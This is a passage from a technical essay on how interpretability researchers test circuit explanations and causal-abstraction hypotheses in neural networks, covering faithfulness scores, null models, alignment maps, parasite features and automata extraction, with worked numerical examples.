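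Other papers use the same words differently. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the network respond alike when the same parts are removed from both. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses "completeness" for whether the chosen heads keep their function on new prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues use "minimality" for the share of the network's edges in the circuit, which doesn't show whether any of the circuit's edges are superfluous. They also measure faithfulness as a distance from the network's output, so a lower score is better.

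The choice of replacement values matters as much as the formula. They can be zeros, averages or activations from another prompt (resampling). Resampling preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. In the example, both sentences should continue with a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zhang and colleagues found that the 26 heads had a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages but 0.644 with resampling.

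Faithfulness can also exceed 1. One automatically discovered circuit for the same task reached 1.486 with averages, which means it favoured the right name more strongly than the network did. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits behind single exam questions and found many scores above 1 or below 0. On one question, the network gave the correct option 0.04 less probability than the average wrong one, and 0.16 less when the question was corrupted. The circuit gave the correct option 0.10 more on the original question. The formula gives about 2.2, although the circuit and the network had opposite preferences. Wu and Barez propose a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes deviations in both directions, and this circuit gets 0.

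### A network with two paths

Faithfulness is not enough, as a tiny network from the dead salmon paper shows. In that network, either of two components, path A or path B, can produce the answer. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit with only path A. The table shows how this circuit scores in that network and in two others, one that needs both paths and one in which each path supplies half of the output.

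| Network | Faithfulness of path A | Score of the complement (path B) |
|---|---|---|
| Either path is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Both paths are needed | 0 | 0 |
| Each path adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A circuit with both paths would score 1 and its complement 0 in all three networks. If either path is enough, path A looks like a complete explanation when run alone, but the answer survives when the researcher ablates it. If both paths are needed, ablating path A destroys the answer, which makes path A look like the whole mechanism until the researcher runs it alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses the same three cases as OR, AND and ADDER gates.

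Ablating the complement tests whether the circuit is sufficient. If the answer survives, the task needs nothing outside the circuit except what the replacement values supply. Ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary. If the answer disappears, the remaining components can't produce it alone. Real networks can have backup paths. GPT-2 small, for example, has "backup" heads that take over copying names when a researcher ablates the main ones.

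The full network passes the tests of both sufficiency and necessity, since it reproduces its own output and ablating it leaves nothing. Offering it as the circuit is like labeling a feature "any text". A circuit with both paths and a hundred useless edges would also pass. Only a test of size or of individual parts can exclude such circuits.

### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, seem to have been the first to turn these conditions into formal statistical tests. They used five null hypotheses:

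- **Equivalence.** The circuit does better than the network on 40 to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, how well the remaining network does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full network does.
- **Minimality.** For each edge of the circuit, removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, more than 90% of the time. The irrelevant edges come from random paths that the researchers add to the circuit.
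- **Sufficiency.** The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time.
- **Partial necessity.** Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time.

A circuit passes the first three tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, and the last two if they do. Too little data therefore makes the first three easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

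The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in networks compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of a certain token. The other four, from trained networks, were the name-completion circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, a greater-than circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

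| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the name-completion circuit, without reducing faithfulness. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but its dataset had only 40 sequences, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

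The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often a circuit does better than the network, but not by how much. A circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail, while one that was far better on half of the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass. The name-completion circuit did better than the network on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did better on 3 to 10%.

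The four discovered circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network. Removing the name-completion or greater-than circuit even did more damage than removing the entire network when the replacement activations came from other prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

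### What random edges exclude

Bayat Makou and colleagues got a much clearer result in June 2026. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, for a task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and the model has to predict D. They compared each circuit with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets, which gives each circuit a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

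This null model is very weak. The random edges could come from anywhere in the network and didn't have to connect to each other. In the largest model, the circuits contained an average of 2.8% of the 80,581 edges. If a task depends on a path of three particular edges, a random set of that size includes all three about once in 46,000 tries. Nearly any circuit with a working path from input to output would beat such sets, even if most of its edges were useless. The result shows that the circuits are better than random sets of edges, but it doesn't rule out a smaller circuit, a different one that works equally well, or one that serves every task.

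Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between the attention heads) for six tasks in five models. For five of the tasks, ablating the circuit clearly did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. They then measured accuracy on each task after ablating the other tasks' circuits. When they extracted the circuits with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. With another extraction method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of these circuits had passed the random comparison because they contained components that the model needs for almost any task.

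Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks but less consistent across prompts. The neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

Several stronger null models are available. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths between input and output, and made them larger than the circuit under test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also compares circuits with same-sized ones made of the components with the largest weights. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats the whole selection procedure after swapping labels within pairs of examples. Its null therefore includes the advantage of selecting whatever looks best by chance, which a fixed random set leaves out.

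Even random sets can be hard to outperform on more complex tasks. For single questions from an astronomy exam, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG needed about 26% of a model's edges before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. They attribute this to the search method, because another method recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on an exam question with only 1.3% of the edges. The choice of replacement values can also hide a difference between a circuit and a random set. In one of the tests in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads or an empty set, but it did better than both with resampling.

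### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model under each of five conditions, with new sequences every time. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency range, and the fifth was a control that drew on all four ranges. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits from the same frequency range, the overlap fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different ranges, it was slightly lower, at 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest.

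Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms, as extracting a separate circuit for each could easily suggest. They added the edges found under only one condition to a core of edges found under all five. The extra edges improved accuracy under the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as under the condition where they were found. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same analysis detected two mechanisms. Its failure to find separate mechanisms for rare and common words is therefore unlikely to come from an insensitive test.

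The differences were visible only because the experiment kept exactly the edges that ACDC selected. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of every selected component, which adds connections that nobody claimed were part of the circuit. Including those extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher distinguish three kinds of variation. The circuit can change with a new sample of prompts, it can change when the prompts are rephrased, and a single circuit can be faithful on average but not on individual prompts. They reduce the first kind with a new way of scoring edges, and consider the third mostly an artefact of the faithfulness formula. The second is harder to remove. In GPT-2 small, they found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement, and the circuits for one group shared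 almost no edges with those for the other. They conclude that a task people can phrase in countless ways may have no single circuit.

The copying experiment shows that low overlap is not enough for that conclusion. A more direct test is to run the circuit from one template on prompts from the other, with everything outside the circuit replaced. The choice of method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

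### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If many circuits are possible, researchers need a score that ranks them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness does. They compared circuits of equal size, so that a larger circuit couldn't win just by keeping more of the network. For each circuit S they computed two quantities:

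F(S) = how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the network's, on 100 prompts

Q(S) = how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network, on 100 other prompts

F is a standard faithfulness score, computed with resampling, averages and zeros. Q was always computed with resampling. For the greater-than task, Q was the share of valid answers. Misranking occurs when one circuit has the higher Q but the other has the higher F.

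In the first experiment, the researchers altered known circuits by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others from the same network. They used no search method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on four language-model tasks. On the greater-than task, using zeros instead of resampling raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q. In one small network with a known mechanism, faithfulness with zeros misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the correct circuit and an altered one, and the preferred circuits were 61 points worse.

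The second experiment compared circuits that automated methods had found for the same four tasks. The table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP (learned mask) | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied, so some of these rates are not far from chance. With resampling, however, the preferred circuit was only 0.9 to 2 points worse on average. On a task with one answer per prompt, each Q is based on 300 answers, so one point is about three answers, and some of these reversals may depend on which prompts happened to be in which set. It was less common for three different faithfulness scores to all rank the worse circuit higher. This happened in 1,354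 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), and in 144 of these (0.9% of the total) that circuit was at least five points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the circuit runs, and the score may then favour the circuit that works better with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in Q by at least half a point. They restored the network's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, then checked whether faithfulness now ranked the circuit with the higher Q above the other.

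The search succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases. For each case, it tried up to 50 random selections of connections on one set of prompts, and a selection counted as a success only if it also worked on the other set. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search succeeded in 49 of the 50 cases in which the original replacements came from other prompts, so realistic activations do not prevent the problem.

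The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the context, at least in the selected cases. It would support the explanation less strongly if the same search could also reverse most correct rankings, because the 96 reversals would then show only that rankings are easy to disturb. Geng and colleagues also point out that restored signals can carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

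A larger difficulty is that Q also relies on resampling, so the standard for judging which circuit is better is itself subject to context distortion. Misranking may increase when F uses zeros partly because F and Q then use different kinds of replacement. Some verdicts might have been reversed if Q had used zeros too. This mismatch can't explain the misranking that occurs when both use resampling, or the preference for altered circuits over a known mechanism. In the other cases, the experiment shows that two ways of evaluating a circuit disagree, but not which one is right.

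### Reproducing the network's errors

Most circuit tests use prompts that the network answers correctly. A circuit that always gave the right answer would do very well on these tests, even though it would reproduce none of the network's errors. Prompts that the network gets wrong are therefore useful hard negatives.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by measuring how often a circuit matches the network's correct answers and, separately, its errors. On name completion, with averages as replacements, the original 26 heads and three automatically discovered circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of the errors. Errors are rare, so failing to match them barely lowers an overall score. In one test set, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 prompts. At that rate, a circuit that matched 99.5% of correct answers and 15% of errors would still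 match the network on 98.8% of prompts.

Circuits may match fewer of the network's errors than its correct answers because the network chose the wrong answers by narrow margins, so any small disturbance could change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers chosen by equally narrow margins, the gap shrank or disappeared in several settings with multiple-choice science questions, but remained in every name-completion test. Giving errors half the total weight during the circuit search raised the share of matched errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

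The original circuit describes how GPT-2 small gets the answer right but leaves out much of what makes it go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 head-and-position combinations to the circuit, the share of matched errors on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Neither random additions of the same size nor a constant push towards the wrong name achieved this.

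A circuit for the docstring task did not have this gap, matching 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. The test requires a task that the network sometimes gets wrong, so Zhang and colleagues left out greater-than, on which earlier work had reported 100% accuracy. Geng and colleagues included errors in Q for most tasks but combined them with the correct answers, so a high Q could hide this gap.

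### Prompts outside the task

The remaining test is whether a circuit produces the behaviour only when the network does. Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John forgot his". The network would presumably continue with an object such as "wallet". But the circuit still receives two names, one of them twice, and by itself it might strongly favour "Mary". If so, the circuit produces behaviour that the network doesn't, and something outside the circuit must normally prevent it.

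To run this test, a researcher would collect prompts that resemble the task but call for a different kind of answer, replace all activations outside the circuit, and check whether the circuit raises the score for the name that appears once. The replacement activations would have to come from prompts that also don't call for a name, because otherwise they could make a name more likely themselves. The baseline would be an empty circuit, with every activation replaced.

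Shi and colleagues and Geng and colleagues ran their circuits only on prompts from the task. Nobody seems to have published a test that runs a language model's circuit alone on prompts from other tasks. Li and Subramani came closest, but they removed a circuit and measured the damage to other tasks, which doesn't show what the circuit does when it runs alone. Their results suggest that many circuits would fail such a test. The circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks shared more than half of their components on average, so a circuit extracted for completing names may also contain much of what the model uses for addition.

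## Matching a network to a hypothesised algorithm

A circuit is the set of parts of a network that do a task, but researchers can agree on the parts and still disagree about what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests whether the network carries out a particular algorithm. If it does, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network should give the same output in both.

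### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. The algorithm adds the ones digits, sets an inner variable called the carry to 1 if their sum is above 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. A test of the carry goes as follows:

1. Pick a base input, such as 27 + 64, and a source input, such as 18 + 11.
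2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the carry from the source. The carry changes from 1 to 0, so the answer changes from 91 to 81.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record its activations at one layer.
4. Apply the alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites the activations as a new set of coordinates, one of which should hold the carry. Replace that coordinate's value for the base with its value for the source.
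5. Turn the coordinates back into activations with the inverse of φ, let the network finish, and check whether it answers 81.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The table shows the algorithm's answers for four swaps.

| Base | Source | Carry before and after | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 |
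| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0 → 1 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 35 + 48 | 1 → 1 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 42 + 23 | 0 → 0 | 29 |

A coordinate with no effect on the network would still score 50% here, because the last two swaps should change nothing.

With the simplest alignment map, which leaves the activations unchanged, we look for the carry in single neurons. Rotating the activations also lets us find a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the rotation through training. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), training adjusts only the map, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed, so that the two agree as often as possible.

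This score appears to measure both coverage and exclusion. Each swap has one predicted answer and one actual answer, so coverage and exclusion are the same number, and an algorithm can't score higher by allowing several answers. The map is flexible, though, because training it lets the researcher choose, from a huge number of ways to read the network, the one that agrees best with the hypothesis.

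### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, randomises whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The hypothesis lists the activations that matter and what each one stands for. The researcher then replaces activations with those from other, randomly chosen inputs. If an activation stands for the carry, the other input must have the same carry. If the hypothesis says that an activation doesn't matter, any input will do. A correct hypothesis implies that the network should still perform about as well as before:

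loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss)

Loss measures how bad the network's predictions are, and the random loss comes from pairing its outputs with the wrong labels.

This test can reject a hypothesis that leaves out something the network relies on. If the network needs the exact sum of the ones digits and the hypothesis includes only the carry, the replacements will scramble that sum and the loss will rise. But a hypothesis that everything matters allows only replacements that change nothing, so it always recovers 100% of the loss. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

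Some specific but false hypotheses also score well, because the replacements can add information. For example, a model might have to guess one bit of a scrambled number that it can't unscramble, with the option of answering "I don't know" for zero points. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round if half the rounds are easy.

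Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, a hard round whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half of the replacements in hard rounds come from such easy rounds, and they turn "I don't know" into the right answer. The average rises to about 2.6 points. A result this far above the original would look suspicious by itself, but in a larger hypothesis the gain could cancel the damage from another error and leave the total near 100%.

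One proposed safeguard is to let an opponent add details to the hypothesis and see whether the score changes much. Nobody has worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide up the computation in incompatible ways.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a more basic problem if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

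- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Every input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, put the carry in one coordinate and keep everything else in the others. After the swap, the coordinates combine the digits of 27 + 64 with a carry of 0. No real input produces this combination, so the map can turn it into any activations, including ones that make the network answer 81. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network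 then gives the algorithm's answer whether or not it ever computed a carry.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the name-completion task from the work on circuits. In their algorithm, the inner variable records whether the giver is the first or second of the two names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their intervention accuracy was lower after training than at initialisation. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training. A linear map's score followed the model's own accuracy on the task much more closely.

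In a second experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither. The algorithm's variables were hard to find in the third layer with a linear map, but the difference between layers disappeared with a non-linear one. The linear result alone therefore doesn't show where the network stores the variables. The non-linear map also scored above 80% on an untrained network.

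A high score supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this score if true / chance of this score if false)

If the test gives 100% whether or not the hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who put the odds at one to ten before the test should still put them at one to ten afterwards. Repeating the test on more swaps won't change that. The label "any text" is uninformative for the same reason.

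Restricting the map to linear functions means a hypothesised algorithm can again fail to match the network, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Other researchers have found evidence that some models arrange numbers along a helix, and a linear map could miss variables stored that way. Researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

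### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already disagreed about false matches with linear maps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network with one input x and three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit records the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching a direction halfway between the first two units adds 2 to each, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The result is the same, but the change came through the second unit, which the network never uses on its own. Makelov and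 colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search produced a direction in one MLP block that seemed to record which of the two names comes first. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire block raised the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same removal only reduced the effect of another direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds), from 140.7% to 127.5%. Further experiments supported the view that the network uses this second direction.

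In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They showed that the third unit in the small example, which Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, also fails the removal test. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect through the output weights leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They argued that genuine representations will usually overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers, so the overlap is just a fact about the network's geometry.

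They also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they routinely found much higher interchange intervention accuracies in their own work, such as around 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single block that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

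The reply shows that the removal test is unreliable, but not that the MLP direction is genuine. Comparing a direction's effect with that of its whole component doesn't show whether the direction is genuine either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the false direction in the small example has exactly the same effect as patching all three units. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote a later version of the paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

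### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider class of false matches that doesn't depend on directions the network ignores. It begins with a thought experiment. English verbs agree with the number of the subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A false algorithm uses the subject's gender instead, giving "the man is" but "the woman are". The thought experiment adds a neuron to a model with normal grammar. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

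Suppose the model also has a direction for the verb's number, where −1 leads to "is" and +1 to "are". A sentence about one man is at (−1, −1), and a sentence about one woman is at (+1, −1). A linear map can define a coordinate that reads only the gender neuron but moves the activations along both directions when someone changes it:

new activations = base + (source gender − base gender) × (1, 1)

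If the base is about a man and the source is about a woman, the new activations are (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". If the source is about another man, nothing changes. The verb now depends on the gender the researcher swaps in, as the false algorithm predicts, even though the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

In general, a parasite feature combines a direction that separates two groups of inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever two such directions exist and the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. A push strong enough to change the output for inputs from different groups then leaves it unchanged for inputs from the same group.

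Real models contain such pairs of directions without anyone adding a neuron. The researchers used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear function to just two coordinates, so the maps are only slightly more flexible than the usual rotations. In Pythia-1b, swapping gender with such a map strongly affected whether the model gave a singular or a plural verb the higher probability. The model must use gender to choose between "he" and "she", so this match isn't explained by Wu and colleagues' defence that real representations can overlap with directions the model doesn't use.

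That algorithm is absurd, so nobody would have believed the result. The carry is a more serious case because earlier researchers had proposed it as a plausible variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, rotations fail to find it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Three further results suggest that this was also a parasite feature:

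- **Geometry.** The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a feature that the researchers considered genuine, the number of a subject and its verb, the inputs already lay in the region that produces the matching output.
- **Ablation.** Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not conclusive.
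- **False algorithms.** The researchers replaced the correct change of 10 with each number from 1 to 9. Changing the carry would then move the sum by 7, for instance, which makes no arithmetical sense. The maps matched every one of these algorithms on at least 96.6% of swaps.

Given the last result, the high score for the correct algorithm is not evidence that the model uses it. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored in a non-linear way that these maps can't capture.

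### Controls for alignment maps

The most direct remedy is to limit the map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance as a selection of the network's own activations, untransformed, so there is no map to train. However, such a test can't recognise a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. Rotations can recognise these variables, and they didn't produce the false match for the carry. But they had some effect in the gender task, and Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

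Testing on new inputs reveals maps that have memorised their training data. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, a map trained on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names. Parasite features can pass this test, because both directions exist in the network for new inputs too. *Parasite Features* also trained a map on reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", where the adjectives should determine the sentiment, to control the sentiment using the type of noun (food or entertainment). On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the type of noun still made the target answer an average of 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

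Deliberately false algorithms can reveal this kind of match, but only if the map could fit them as easily as the real hypothesis. For the network that compared pairs, one alternative algorithm only stored the first input. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were too small to fit it. Someone who used it as the only control might conclude that false algorithms fail the test, even though the main algorithm scored over 80% on an untrained network. The false versions of addition were better controls because they differed from the hypothesis only in the number that the carry adds. Randomly initialised networks are also useful controls, but they can miss parasite features that appear only with training.

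### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Swaps and scrubbing mainly judge an algorithm by the network's final output, so the steps in between may be wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require the steps to match as well. The researcher needs one function that translates activations into the algorithm's symbols, and another that translates symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms at every step:

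| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Network and algorithm, each from the input up to this step | Their states, in symbols |
| Component equivalence | This step of the algorithm, starting from the network's previous state | The network's next state, in symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | The algorithm up to this step, then the network | The network's normal output |
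| Component replaceability | The network, with only this step replaced | The network's normal output |

For each axiom, ε is the share of inputs on which the match fails. Palumbo and colleagues report a 95% upper confidence bound for ε. The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can add up across steps. If each of 20 steps fails on 3% of inputs, the full sequence could fail on as many as 60%.

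The first case study was a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. It can be true if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The network was right 99.76% of the time. According to the explanation, its first block parses the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test assignments, and the network outputs yes if any of these neurons is active.

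The account of the first block matched the network's state on every test formula (ε = 0.00004) if the order within a clause didn't count. Replacing the block with the explanation changed up to 4.2% of answers. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules:

| Rules for the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' states | Change the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
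| Simpler rules | 30.9% | 0.29% |

Testing only the outputs would favour the simpler rules, even though they describe the neurons less well. One active neuron is enough to produce a yes, so errors about the others often don't change the answer. The low figures in the last column also depend on translating "active" into an unusually high activation. Without that choice, the replacements changed 24.9% and 13.5% of answers.

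The second case study tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the network converts the numbers into sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the largest total. Palumbo and colleagues found a perfect match on the test data (ε = 0.0003), but for the middle step they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything afterwards. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the two equivalence axioms failed completely for that step (ε = 1). The definition of equality therefore needs to be justified before the test. Ignoring the order within a clause is easy to justify because the order doesn't change the clause's meaning. Counting states as equal because they have the same later effects makes the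 check on that step much more like another test of the output.

Unlike swaps, the axioms use one input at a time, so they never combine the digits of one sum with the carry from another. An algorithm that matches the school method's answers and inner steps on every ordinary sum could therefore pass all four axioms, even if changing its carry would move the sum by 7. Telling it apart from the school method requires a swap, with a map too limited to make both algorithms succeed.

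## Extracted rules and automata: comparing what the rules allow with what the network does

A researcher can extract rules from a network instead of proposing an algorithm and looking for it there. For networks that process sequences, the rules often take the form of a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, and each time it reads a symbol, the symbol and the current state determine the next state, which may be the same one. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. Its language is the set of strings it accepts.

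Suppose a network accepts exactly those strings of a and b that never contain "bb". Three states are enough to describe it:

| State | After an a | After a b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start, or last symbol was a) | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 (last symbol was b) | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3 ("bb" has occurred) | 3 | 3 | no |

An extraction method might instead return an automaton with a single accepting state that every symbol leads back to. This automaton accepts every string. If the researcher checks it only on strings the network accepts, it is always right, so coverage is 100%. But the network accepts only 8 of the 16 strings of length 4, so exclusion is 50% at that length. At length 10, it is 14%. The table compares this automaton with three others.

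| Strings the automaton accepts | Coverage, length 4 | Exclusion, length 4 | Coverage, length 10 | Exclusion, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all strings | 100% | 8/16 = 50% | 100% | 144/1,024 = 14% |
| strings without "bbb" | 100% | 8/13 = 62% | 100% | 144/504 = 29% |
| strings without "bb" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| strings of a only | 1/8 = 13% | 100% | 1/144 = 0.7% | 100% |

For the first two automata, exclusion approaches zero as strings get longer, because longer strings have more places where "bb" can occur. An exclusion figure therefore means little unless the researcher also gives the string length.

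Checking one symbol at a time is much more lenient than comparing complete strings. At each step of the 144 strings of length 10 that the network accepts, a researcher could compare the next symbols allowed by the one-state automaton and by the network. These differ only after a b, at about a quarter of the steps, where the network allows one of the two symbols and the automaton allows both. On average, the network allows 87% of the next symbols that the automaton allows, although it accepts only 14% of the complete strings that the automaton accepts.

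### The flower model

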